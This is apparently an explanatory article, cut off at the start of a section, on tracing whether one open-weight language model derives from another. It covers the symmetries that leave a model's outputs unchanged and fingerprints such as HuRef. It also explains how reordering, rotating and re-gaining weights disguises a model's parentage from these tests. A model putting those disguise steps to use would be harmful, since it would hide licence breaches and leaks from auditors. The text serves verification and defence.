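# Tracing derivatives of open-weight models when the weights can be rearranged without changing the outputs

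## What makes one model a derivative of another

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, usually under a licence. People can train the downloaded model further, shrink it or blend it with another model, then publish the result under a new name. The result is a derivative, which is a model that inherits weights from an earlier one. Lineage tracing means establishing afterwards whether one model descends from another. Developers need it to pursue leaks and licence breaches, the two situations that Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) single out in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. Auditors can use it too, because open-weight models are hard to monitor once released.

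In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without saying that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy and found the model's ID in an outgoing request. Cursor then confirmed the origin. One of its vice-presidents said the base model accounted for about a quarter of total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted.

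So the matter ended quickly, and nobody had to compare weights. If the ID had stayed hidden and Cursor had denied the link, the accusers would have needed a precise claim and a way to check it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models at issue are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its embedding matrix holds one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The row for a token becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds its result to. A layer that computes F turns the vector x into x + F(x).

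Before a layer uses the vector x, a normalisation step rescales it. The common version divides x by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. These multipliers, called the norm gain, limit how anyone can rotate the residual stream without changing the outputs.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions in the text. Three matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much of the second position's value is added to the first, and an output matrix maps the weighted sum of values back into the residual stream. Most models run many of these attention computations, called heads, in parallel.

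The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write the gated form that most current models use as

D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)).

The gate matrix G and the up matrix U each map the d numbers in x to a longer list of h numbers. The function σ acts on each entry of Gx separately, ⊙ multiplies the result by Ux entry by entry, and the down matrix D maps the product back to length d. The h entries in the middle are the hidden units, each with its own row in G, row in U and column in D.

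The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, with d = 4,096 and h = 11,008. The feed-forward part of each layer therefore has about 135 million weights. Across all layers, that comes to 4.3 billion, well over half the model, which is one reason so many lineage tests use these weights.

### Which operations pass weights on

Fine-tuning trains a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) a little longer on more specialised examples. Each weight in the new model is an old weight plus a correction. LoRA, a variant that uses fewer computing resources, learns the correction to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices, and people often add that product to the weights before releasing the model.

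Continued pretraining does the same thing on a much larger scale, and the weights are still inherited, however much they change. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a data mix of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. Zhu and colleagues count 750 billion further training tokens for Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

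Pruning sets small weights to zero or removes whole layers or hidden units. Meta made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by pruning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 32 layers to 28 and from 14,336 hidden units per layer to 8,192. A pruned model inherits the weights that remain. A quantised model also inherits its weights, but stores them at lower precision.

In upcycling, the builder fills a larger model with copies of a smaller model's weights. The result is usually a mixture of experts, a model in which each layer has several feed-forward blocks and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. Within a layer, every block starts as a copy of the same block from the smaller model, while the router is typically trained from scratch, so the new model contains both inherited and new weights.

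Merging combines two or more models by arithmetic on their weights. In one popular recipe, the merged matrix is W = B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B), where B comes from a shared base model, the Wᵢ come from different fine-tunes of it, and the λᵢ set the proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) observe in *modelDNA* that all the mainstream recipes are linear or nearly linear. A merged model therefore inherits from each of its parents. Merging is widespread among language models. In the data from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), it is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models.

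Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs, does not by itself make the student a derivative of the teacher. In the plain case, the student starts from fresh random weights, so it inherits none of the teacher's. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale. If the accusation is correct, Moonshot's models would have gained something from OpenAI's, perhaps a great deal. They would still not be derivatives, so comparing weights could not support OpenAI's complaint.

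A model's label can mislead, though, so one has to know where a distilled model's initial weights came from. DistilGPT2 is a distilled version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and Zhu and colleagues class the two as related, which matches the test result. The two are related because DistilGPT2 started with a selection of GPT-2's layers and was then trained to imitate it.

### The definition: a shared random initialisation

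A developer who trains a model from scratch first fills its matrices with random numbers. Under the definition used in the lineage tests, two models share weight ancestry if their weights go back to the same random initialisation, and they are independent if they began from separate ones.

Zhu and colleagues formalize the question by treating training as a function A that turns starting weights into final weights. A includes the data, the order of the batches and every other training choice, so only the starting weights count as random. One model is A₁(θ₁) and the other is A₂(θ₂). If θ₁ and θ₂ are drawn independently, the finished models are also independent, whatever A₁ and A₂ are. The null hypothesis of their tests is that the two models are independent. A small p-value (the probability that independent models would resemble each other at least as strongly as the two being tested) is evidence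 against that hypothesis.

Under this definition, two models can have the same architecture and training data and still be unrelated. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two 7-billion-parameter models with the architecture of OLMo, a fully open model, on the same dataset, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training between 100 million and 18 billion tokens. Their test on the feed-forward weights gave p-values from 0.64 to 0.82, which is no sign of a relation. The version they designed to work even on disguised models gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027. One value that low among the sixteen they report is unremarkable, but it is the last in a falling series, and 18 billion tokens is early in the training of a model this size, so a longer run would have been useful.

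A shared name or maker doesn't show that one model derives from another, either. Llama 2 isn't derived from the first Llama, although Meta made both and their 7-billion-parameter versions have the same design. Version 1.1 of the chat model Vicuna derives from the first Llama and version 1.5 from Llama 2, so the two versions have no common ancestor.

A student model trained from fresh weights counts as unrelated to its teacher, even if it imitates the teacher perfectly. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested this with their lineage score, which is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for independent ones. Using small GPT-2-style models of about 30 million parameters, they found that fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants all scored 0.855 or more, while distilled students averaged 0.002, no higher than independent models. The test would have been more demanding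 if the students had imitated their teacher well enough to be hard to tell from it. Distillation raised their agreement with the teacher's top choice of token by 1.4 percentage points, to 79%.

Calling a student independent of its teacher is also somewhat loose. The student's training signal came from the teacher, so in the strict probabilistic sense its weights do depend on the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues treat the two as independent by convention. This probably does little harm, because their exact test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, and a model's outputs carry no information about that order.

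The relation is symmetric, so if A is related to B, then B is related to A. The finding fits three histories equally well: B came from A, A came from B, or both came from another model. It therefore doesn't show that one developer copied the other. Two companies that each fine-tune Llama 2 in good faith, for example, end up with related models. Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation that their method can't separate these cases, and Thakur and Khoury state that determining direction requires metadata. Release dates or training logs might provide that metadata.

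A model made by averaging two unrelated models is related to both, though the parents remain unrelated to each other. Merging also makes it unclear how much a model must inherit to count as a derivative. In one of their benchmarks, Thakur and Khoury counted a merge as related when the reference model contributed at least half, and a model with transplanted layers as related when at least 8 of its 16 blocks came from the reference. They chose those cut-offs for scoring. StripedHyena-Nous-7B took only some of its layers from the French company Mistral's 7B model, so it makes more sense to test it component by component, as Zhu and colleagues do. Cursor's figure of a quarter of the compute describes how much work Cursor did, not the model's ancestry, because the weights go back to Kimi's initialisation either way. That ancestry does not settle whether a licence imposes any duty.

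### Hashes, model cards and watermarks

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Hashes can identify exact copies of a model, because two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a hash cannot link a model to even a lightly fine-tuned version of it.

The next place to look is the model's own documentation. Hugging Face, the main public repository, held about 2.9 million models in July 2026. It gives publishers a page for describing each model (the model card) and a field for naming the base model. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the field is optional and nobody verifies it. In 2025 Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent and only 8% gave licence details. More heavily used models also have gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026),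 Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated machine-readable inventories for the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They found the basic identifying fields complete but much of the model-card information thin or absent.

The study checked only whether a field was filled in, not whether the entry was true. A publisher who wants to hide a parent model can enter a false one. Most publishers leave the field empty, so an empty field is no evidence of concealment.

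Signed records would be stronger evidence. Erfan and colleagues describe systems that sign hashes of the data and the model during training. Someone has to run such a system at the time, so it cannot help with models already in circulation that were trained without one.

Watermarks also have to be in place before release. A model watermark is a signal that the developer plants, such as a pattern in the weights or a secret prompt that triggers a fixed reply. If it survives, it is good evidence, because only the developer holds the key. But it may not last. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey by Lukas and colleagues of watermarks for image classifiers, in which no scheme reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning. Text watermarks, which mark what a model writes, are even less useful for open weights, because they typically work by adjusting how the software picks each token, and whoever runs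 a downloaded model controls that software.

The alternative is a fingerprint, a quantity computed from the model as it stands, with nothing planted in advance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, use "fingerprint" only for this unplanted kind and "watermark" for anything embedded. Xu and colleagues call both kinds fingerprints, describing the unplanted kind as intrinsic and the embedded kind as invasive. Liu and colleagues, whose usage is clearer, also point out that without a planted mark the conclusion is generally probabilistic and lacks a cryptographic guarantee.

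### With the weights, or through outputs only

The tests a verifier can run depend on its access to the models. Liu and colleagues distinguish white-box access, where the weights are available, from black-box access, where the verifier can only send queries and read the replies. Grey-box access exposes limited internal information. In a dispute over an open-weight parent, the parent's weights are public, so the verifier is limited only by its access to the suspect model. If a company offers its model only as an online service or inside a product, outsiders can see just the outputs.

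Outputs are weaker evidence of ancestry than weights, because unrelated models can behave alike and a derivative can behave differently from its parent. Zhu and colleagues measured the distance between models' next-token probabilities. Code Llama, which Meta trained from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than the original Llama and Amber were, though both of those were trained independently. Their tests on the weights classified the same models correctly. Query-based methods may still be the only option when a suspect model is available only through an online service.

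Comparing two models' weight matrices entry by entry is often enough to identify an ordinary fine-tune. It can fail completely if someone has reordered the hidden units of one model, which takes little effort and doesn't change its outputs.

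## Which weight changes leave a model's outputs the same

The example below uses a feed-forward block, D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)), with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Here σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The "Original" column follows the input x = (1, 2) through one set of weights. The "Changed" column swaps the two units and flips the signs of the up row and down weight of the unit that was originally first.

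| | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gate rows (G) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Up rows (U) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, −1), (−1, −1) |
| Down weights (D) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| σ(Gx) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Ux | (3, −1) | (−1, −3) |
| Entry-by-entry product | (3, −2) | (−2, −3) |
| Output | 1 | 1 |

The outputs agree for every other input too, because both versions compute ReLU(x₁)(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂)(x₁ − x₂). But the weights look unrelated when compared by cosine similarity, a common measure that multiplies matching entries of two matrices, adds the products and divides by the product of the matrices' norms. It is 1 for identical matrices and close to 0 for most unrelated ones. For the two up matrices the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1, so the similarity is 0. It is also 0 for the gate matrices and the down weights.

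A function-preserving change, or symmetry, is a weight change that leaves the model's output the same for every input, apart from rounding. Low similarity between two models is weak evidence that they are unrelated unless the verifier has accounted for these changes. The possible changes depend on the architecture.

### Hidden units

Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Reordering the rows of G and U, and the columns of D to match, gives

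DPᵀ(σ(PGx) ⊙ (PUx)) = DPᵀP(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)).

The first step works because σ acts on each entry separately, and the second because PᵀP is the identity. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the hidden units in each layer can have their own order without affecting any other layer. The number of possible orders for the 11,008 hidden units in a layer of Llama 2 7B has about 39,700 digits.

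The second family uses a diagonal matrix C with no zeros on its diagonal:

DC⁻¹(σ(Gx) ⊙ (CUx)) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)).

One change that leaves the outputs the same is to multiply each unit's row in the up-projection matrix by a number and divide its column in the down-projection matrix by the same number. A sign flip is the case where the number is −1. Zhu and colleagues list this change with one constant for a whole layer, but the outputs also stay the same if each unit has a different constant.

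The gate row can be changed in fewer ways, because its result goes through σ. Llama models use the smooth function SiLU, and doubling its input doesn't double its output, so rescaling the gate row would change the result. With ReLU, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, but this doesn't hold for negative numbers. Older feed-forward blocks have no separate up branch, only σ between two matrices. Their hidden units can still change order, but with most choices of σ they can't change sign or scale.

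### The residual stream

The layers share one residual stream, so a change to its coordinates must be applied throughout the model. The relevant changes multiply the stream by an orthogonal matrix, a square matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity. This preserves the length of every vector. Orthogonal matrices can include reflections, but papers such as *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) call them all rotations. Permutations and sign flips of the coordinates are special cases.

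Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that a transformer whose normalisation has no gain gives the same outputs after these replacements:

- the embedding matrix E becomes EQ;
- each matrix W that reads from the stream (query, key, value, gate and up) becomes WQ;
- each matrix W that writes to the stream (attention output and down) becomes QᵀW;
- the final output matrix O, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, becomes OQ.

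Where the original model's stream holds x, the new model's stream holds Qᵀx. The two vectors have the same length, so normalisation divides them by the same number. A reading matrix then computes WQQᵀx = Wx, so the hidden units and attention heads receive the same input as before. Their result goes back into the stream as QᵀF(x), and the sum is Qᵀx + QᵀF(x) = Qᵀ(x + F(x)). The next layer therefore starts from its usual input, rotated, and the output matrix cancels the rotation after the last layer. All layers must use the same Q because they add to the same vector. If the writing matrices have biases, those rotate too.

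Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, count (n² − n)/2 free parameters in the rotation Q for a stream of width n, which is 8,386,560 at width 4,096. A rotation can vary continuously in all those directions, whereas there are only finitely many permutations.

An entry-by-entry comparison will almost never reveal that a weight matrix W and its copy WQ are related if Q is a random rotation. If the rows of W have no preferred direction, the cosine similarity between W and WQ is the trace of Q (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by n. According to results that Zhang and Goldstein cite, the trace of a large random rotation behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so it rarely falls outside ±3. With n = 4,096, the similarity would then be below 0.001.

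Multiplying the stream by a constant c also preserves the outputs, because normalisation divides c out. However, normalisation usually includes a small number ε to avoid division by zero. For the match to be exact, ε must also be multiplied by c², as in the proof in *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

The rows of the embedding matrix keep their order under all of these changes. Zeng and colleagues leave out changes that mix rows because the model could hardly recover the tokens afterwards. Someone could reorder the rows by renumbering the vocabulary, but the tokenizer, which converts text into token numbers, would need the same renumbering. A verifier can therefore match rows by the text of their tokens.

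### Whether normalisation allows every rotation

Published checkpoints have norm gains. Llama 2 7B has 65 gain vectors, two for each layer and one before the output matrix. A reading matrix W computes W(γ ⊙ n), where n is the normalised stream and γ is the gain. Researchers disagree about which changes this allows. Zeng and colleagues conclude that only constant scaling, permutations and sign flips of the embeddings can generally pass through normalisation, but Zhu and colleagues admit any rotation, as do Zhang and Goldstein.

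The narrower result comes from requiring the gain to remain a list of separate multipliers. After a rotation, the model would need a new gain γ′ that turns Qᵀn into Qᵀ(γ ⊙ n). That requires

diag(γ′) = Qᵀ diag(γ) Q,

where diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the stream has two coordinates with gains 1 and 3, and Q is a rotation by 45 degrees. The right-hand side then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The off-diagonal 1s mix the two coordinates, which no pair of separate multipliers can do. A permutation merely reorders the gains, and a sign flip leaves them alone, so both pass. A general rotation passes only in special cases, for instance when all the gains are equal.

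But the gain doesn't have to stay where it is. Since W(γ ⊙ n) = (W diag(γ))n, multiplying each column of W by its gain and then setting every gain to 1 leaves the function unchanged. In the example, a row (2, 1) behind gains of 1 and 3 does the same work as a row (2, 3) behind gains of 1. Once the gains are 1, nothing stands in the way of a rotation, and the reading matrix becomes W diag(γ)Q. Zhu and colleagues also allow an arbitrary new gain γ′ with no zeros, which the next matrix cancels:

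W′ = W diag(γ) Q diag(1/γ′).

The gains in a suspect model can thus look ordinary and still have no resemblance to the parent's.

Both results are correct under their own assumptions. Zeng and colleagues study which changes pass through a normalisation step that keeps its diagonal gain. The wider result covers the whole model and holds because the neighbouring matrices can absorb the gain. Zhang and Goldstein prove their version for normalisation without a gain, and also prove the converse, that rotations are the only linear changes that commute with this normalisation. The wider result is the one that matters to a verifier, because anyone who can edit the gains can also edit the matrices next to them. A method that allows only for permutations and sign changes in the stream therefore misses most of the possible changes.

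Engineers routinely absorb gains into adjacent matrices. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for storing models in 4 bits, does this before it rotates. *TPLA* (2025), a method for spreading attention over several processors, writes the gain as a separate matrix and then absorbs it. Ashkboos and colleagues also absorb the gain, but mention it only in a footnote.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the wider result on real models. They found no measurable difference between the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 7B and those of a rotated copy. Rotating Vicuna 1.5 left its log divergence from Llama 2 unchanged at −10.874.

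Some architectures restrict rotation further. LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer preserves the outputs. Flipping the sign of a single coordinate doesn't preserve them either, because it changes the average. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by building the subtraction into the embedding matrix and the writing matrices, which turns the model into an equivalent one with the simpler normalisation. This also requires a change to the model's code, which a verifier can see.

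The narrower rule of Zeng and colleagues applies to models that normalise a layer's result just before adding it to the stream, because there is no matrix between the normalisation and the addition to absorb the normalisation's gain. *QuaRot* assumes the more common arrangement, with normalisation only at the start of each block.

Absorbing the final gain also has a visible side effect in models that use one matrix as both the embedding and the output matrix, as Qwen2.5-0.5B does. It changes the output matrix but not the embedding, so the model generally needs two separate matrices afterwards. An unexpected second matrix would be worth asking about, though it doesn't prove anything.

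### Attention heads

At a given position, attention adds the following vector to the stream:

Σₕ Oₕ(Σⱼ aₕⱼ Vₕxⱼ).

The sums run over the heads h and the text positions j. The vector xⱼ is the normalised stream at position j, Vₕ and Oₕ are head h's parts of the value and output matrices, and aₕⱼ is the attention weight that head h gives to position j.

An attention layer sums its heads' outputs, so the heads can change places as long as each keeps its own query, key, value and output weights. Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. According to Zhang and Goldstein, query heads in these models can still change places within their group, and a whole group can move together with its key and value heads. A query head can't move to another group unless the two groups have the same keys and values.

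The next change happens inside a head. For any invertible matrix M,

OₕM⁻¹(Σⱼ aₕⱼ MVₕxⱼ) = Oₕ(Σⱼ aₕⱼ Vₕxⱼ).

Each attention weight aₕⱼ is a single number and nothing nonlinear happens between Vₕ and Oₕ, so M factors out of the sum and cancels. M can be any invertible matrix, not just a rotation. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) gives this identity for a single attention computation. With several heads, each needs its own M, because the heads weight the positions differently and mixing their values would change the result. Heads that share values must also share M.

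Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads of width 128. The choice of M gives each head 128² = 16,384 free parameters, for a total of 16.8 million, twice as many as the rotation of the residual stream. Restricting M to rotations, as Zhang and Goldstein do when they define their group of changes, would leave 8.3 million.

Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. Without position encoding, one could multiply the queries by any invertible C and the keys by the inverse of Cᵀ. The two cancel in the dot product, and Zhang and colleagues include this change in their list. Most current models, however, use rotary position encoding, which puts information about position directly into the queries and keys. It divides the coordinates of each head into pairs, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and turns that point through an angle proportional to its position in the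 text. Different pairs turn at different speeds. If R(i) is the turn at position i, the dot product of a query q at position i and a key k at position j is

(R(i)q)·(R(j)k) = qᵀR(j − i)k,

so it depends on the distance between the positions.

A change to the queries and keys must still cancel after the position encoding's rotations are applied. Zeng and colleagues show that each pair of coordinates can be rotated by a different angle, provided the query and key rotate by the same angle. Rotations in the same plane commute, so the extra angle cancels at any position. The query pair can also be multiplied by a factor if the key pair is divided by it. A rotation that mixes different pairs would change the outputs, because the encoding rotates them at different speeds. This leaves a head of width 128 with 64 free angles and 64 scale factors, compared with 16,384 free parameters without the encoding.

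This corrects two formulas in the literature. Zhu and colleagues list arbitrary rotations of the query and key matrices among the changes that preserve a model's outputs, but the attention formula in their proof has no rotary encoding. Llama models use rotary encoding, so some of these rotations change their outputs.

The other case is models with QK-norm, which also normalises the queries and keys. Its gain is applied right before the rotary encoding, with no matrix in between to absorb it. Zhang and Goldstein reduce the permitted changes in such models to sign flips of individual coordinates. But the two coordinates that the rotary encoding rotates as a pair have to flip together, because flipping only one is a reflection, which reverses the direction of the rotation and changes the dot products between queries and keys at different positions.

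### The changes side by side

The freedom in the last column is for Llama 2 7B.

| Change | Weights it touches | What restricts it | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation of hidden units | Gate rows, up rows and down columns of one layer | Gate and up rows move together | 11,008! orders per layer |
| Sign flip or reciprocal scaling of hidden units | Up rows and down columns of one layer | The activation function generally excludes the gate rows | 11,008 multipliers per layer |
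| Permutation or sign flip of the residual stream | Embeddings, norm gains, output matrix and every matrix that reads or writes | Same change in all layers; LayerNorm excludes flips of single coordinates | 4,096! orders and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ sign patterns |
| Rotation of the residual stream | The same weights | Same rotation in all layers; adjacent matrices must absorb the gain | 8,386,560 parameters |
| Reordering of attention heads | Query, key, value and output parts of each head | Heads that share keys and values stay together | 32! orders per layer |
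| Change inside the value-output pair | Value and output parts of one head | No mixing between heads | 16,384 parameters per head |
| Rotation of queries and keys | Query and key parts of one head | Rotary encoding keeps it within coordinate pairs; QK-norm narrows it further | 64 angles per head |

People can combine all of these changes, but the continuous ones in the table have only about 26 million free parameters in total, while the model has 6.7 billion weights. Someone can use them to make every matrix look unfamiliar, but can't set every weight independently. Some relations between the weights therefore remain, and a verifier can compare them.

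The table is incomplete. Zhu and colleagues state that they can't enumerate every change that preserves a model's outputs, and Zhang and Goldstein give the same caveat about their own list. Some changes are possible only for particular weights. If two hidden units have identical gate and up rows, for example, only the sum of their down columns affects the outputs, so any amount can be subtracted from one column and added to the other. If a unit's down column is zero, its gate and up rows can take any values. A method that withstands every change in the table might therefore still fail on one outside it.

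A suspect model may also have gone through further training. Zeng and colleagues write its embedding matrix as the parent's matrix times a transformation, plus an error term for other changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning or pruning. A verifier knows neither the transformation nor the error term. The model's outputs also won't exactly match the parent's, so a verifier can't require matching outputs before suspecting a transformation that, on its own, preserves them.

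Zhang and Goldstein report that output-preserving changes inside attention heads are absent in almost all real cases, including every model in LeaFBench, a benchmark for fingerprinting methods. This makes sense because most makers of derivatives have no reason to hide the parent model. The finding is weaker evidence of how often makers who do want to hide it use such changes, because a successfully disguised model would be unlikely to appear in a benchmark where the relations between models are known.

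### Why people rotate weights openly

Papers on fingerprinting tend to call these changes attacks. Zhang and colleagues, for example, refer to a "permutation attack" and a "linear mapping attack". Papers on compression use the same algebra to make models smaller or faster, and call it computational invariance, the name Ashkboos and colleagues gave it.

*SliceGPT* compresses a model by rotating its residual stream so that the directions with the most variation come first, then deleting the last coordinates and the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation alone leaves the outputs unchanged. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B this way, and the model kept 99% of its zero-shot performance. The smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. The theorem allows only a single rotation Q, but the method chooses a separate one for each block, so it adds a small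 correction matrix to each residual connection.

Rotation also helps with quantisation. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If one coordinate of a vector is far larger than the others, the 16 values must be spaced widely enough to cover it, and the small coordinates all round to nearly the same value. A rotation can spread the large value across several coordinates. For example, it can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length and half the maximum. *QuaRot* uses rotations to remove such outliers, so a model may have rotated weights simply because someone prepared it to run on cheaper hardware.

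Rotations have other uses. *ProcrustesGPT* searches for the rotations that make weight matrices easiest to compress. *La RoSA* (2025) rotates the vectors passed between blocks so that the model can skip more computation, and merges the rotations into the weights to avoid extra work at run time. With a similar aim, *TopK-Guided* (2026) rotates the weights once in advance and runs all its experiments on the rotated version. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses rotated weights in private inference to protect the user's data.

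A rotated checkpoint therefore shows at most that someone processed the weights, which doesn't prove concealment. A publisher who names the parent and the quantisation method has explained the rotation sufficiently. Norm gains that all equal 1 are expected from these tools, so they aren't suspicious in themselves. New, irregular gains that the next matrices exactly cancel would be harder to explain, since none of these methods requires them. Even then, the weights could show only what someone did to them. Evidence of intent would have to come from something else, such as a false statement about how the model was trained.

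## Fingerprints that the changes cannot alter

Some combinations of a model's weights stay the same when someone rearranges the weights. Such a quantity is an invariant, and the simplest invariants are matrix products. In the two-unit feed-forward block from before, the original and changed up matrices have a cosine similarity of 0, but multiplying the down weights by the up rows gives the same result in both versions:

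- original: 1·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (2, 0)
- changed: 1·(1, −1) − 1·(−1, −1) = (2, 0)

The product DU is a sum with one term for each hidden unit. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, and any factor on a unit's up row cancels against its reciprocal in the down column. For a permutation P and a diagonal matrix C,

(DPᵀC⁻¹)(CPU) = DU.

This works only if the disguise affects the two matrices in opposite ways. In the same example, the product of the down weights and the gate rows changes from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), because the sign flip changes the down weights but not the gate rows.

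DU still has a row and a column for every coordinate of the residual stream, so reordering or rotating the stream changes DU. The methods below differ mainly in how they deal with those coordinates.

### HuRef: products expressed in tokens

HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, uses the embedding matrix E to replace stream coordinates with tokens. Write Wq, Wk, Wv and Wo for the query, key, value and attention output matrices of a layer. HuRef's three products, which Zhu and colleagues restate in their own analysis, are then

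- M₁ = E Wqᵀ Wk Eᵀ
- M₂ = E Wvᵀ Woᵀ Eᵀ
- M₃ = E Gᵀ Dᵀ Eᵀ

The use of the gate matrix G in M₃ is an inference by Zhu and colleagues from HuRef's experiments.

Suppose someone reorders the stream with a permutation P and also applies an invertible matrix C inside the query-key pair. E becomes EP, Wq becomes CWqP, and Wk becomes (Cᵀ)⁻¹WkP. The first product of the disguised model is

(EP)(CWqP)ᵀ((Cᵀ)⁻¹WkP)(EP)ᵀ
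= E(PPᵀ)Wqᵀ(Cᵀ(Cᵀ)⁻¹)Wk(PPᵀ)Eᵀ
= E Wqᵀ Wk Eᵀ.

Each bracket in the second line is the identity, so the changes cancel. Sign flips of the stream cancel in the same way. The norm gains don't affect this, because a permutation only moves them to new positions and M₁ doesn't contain them.

The entry of M₁ in row s and column t is the dot product of the query for token s and the key for token t, computed from their raw embeddings. Rearranging the weights can change the coordinates of the stream, but each row and column still corresponds to the same token, so the verifier can compare two models' matrices entry by entry using cosine similarity. Between Llama 2 7B and its fine-tune Vicuna 1.5, Zhu and colleagues measured a similarity of 1.0 for M₁ and about 0.99 for the other two.

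HuRef uses a sample of tokens, and the choice of tokens can make two unrelated models look alike. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the rival method SELF, used 100 rounds of a genetic algorithm to find tokens that raised the HuRef similarity between Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95%. A verifier should therefore fix the tokens before the comparison and not let the accuser pick them.

### How new norm gains defeat HuRef

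A general rotation Q of the stream requires the neighbouring matrices to absorb the norm gain. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of the old gains and Γ′ that of the new ones. Each reading matrix W becomes WΓQ(Γ′)⁻¹, and the first product becomes

M₁′ = E S Wqᵀ Wk Sᵀ Eᵀ, where S = Q(Γ′)⁻¹QᵀΓ.

The product is generally the same only if S is the identity, which requires Γ′ = QᵀΓQ, and most rotations don't meet that condition.

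Zhu and colleagues measured the effect by comparing Llama 2 7B with a copy they had rotated and given new gains. The similarity of M₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.077, lower than for any of three independently trained models.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| First Llama (independent) | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| AmberChat (independent) | 0.129 | −0.009 | 0.020 |
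| OpenLLaMA (independent) | 0.108 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Llama 2 7B, rotated | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
| Vicuna 1.5, rotated | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| Nous-Hermes, a Llama 2 fine-tune, rotated | 0.033 | 0.072 | 0.106 |

On M₂ and M₃ the rotated models score slightly above the independent ones, so rotation doesn't completely hide their origin. The algebra suggests this is because S appears twice in M₁ but only once in each of the others, and Q(Γ′)⁻¹Qᵀ is on average a multiple of the identity for a random rotation. But the differences are small, and three independent models are too few to set a threshold between 0.04 and 0.10.

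Changing the gains can alter M₁ even without a rotation. If Q is the identity, S is the diagonal matrix of the ratios between old and new gains, so making a few of the new gains very small can make a few coordinates dominate the product. Software that absorbs the gains into the weights, as many compression tools do, also alters M₁, even when nobody intends to disguise the model.

The algebra also shows how to repair the product. The verifier can multiply every reading matrix by its own model's gains before using it. The disguised model's WΓQ(Γ′)⁻¹ then becomes WΓQ, and the corrected first product is

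E(WqΓ)ᵀ(WkΓ)Eᵀ,

in which both the rotation and the new gains cancel exactly. So the failure that Zhu and colleagues found comes from leaving the gains out, and isn't a limit on what matrix products can do. Whether the corrected products separate related from unrelated models as well as the old ones is a matter for experiment.

M₃ has another weakness if it does use the gate matrix. Flipping the sign of half the hidden units changes D but not G, as in the two-unit example, and so scrambles their product. Zhu and colleagues' test wouldn't have revealed this because they multiplied all units in a layer by the same constant, which cosine similarity ignores. Using the up matrix instead would solve the problem.

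### GhostSpec and SELF: keeping only the spectrum

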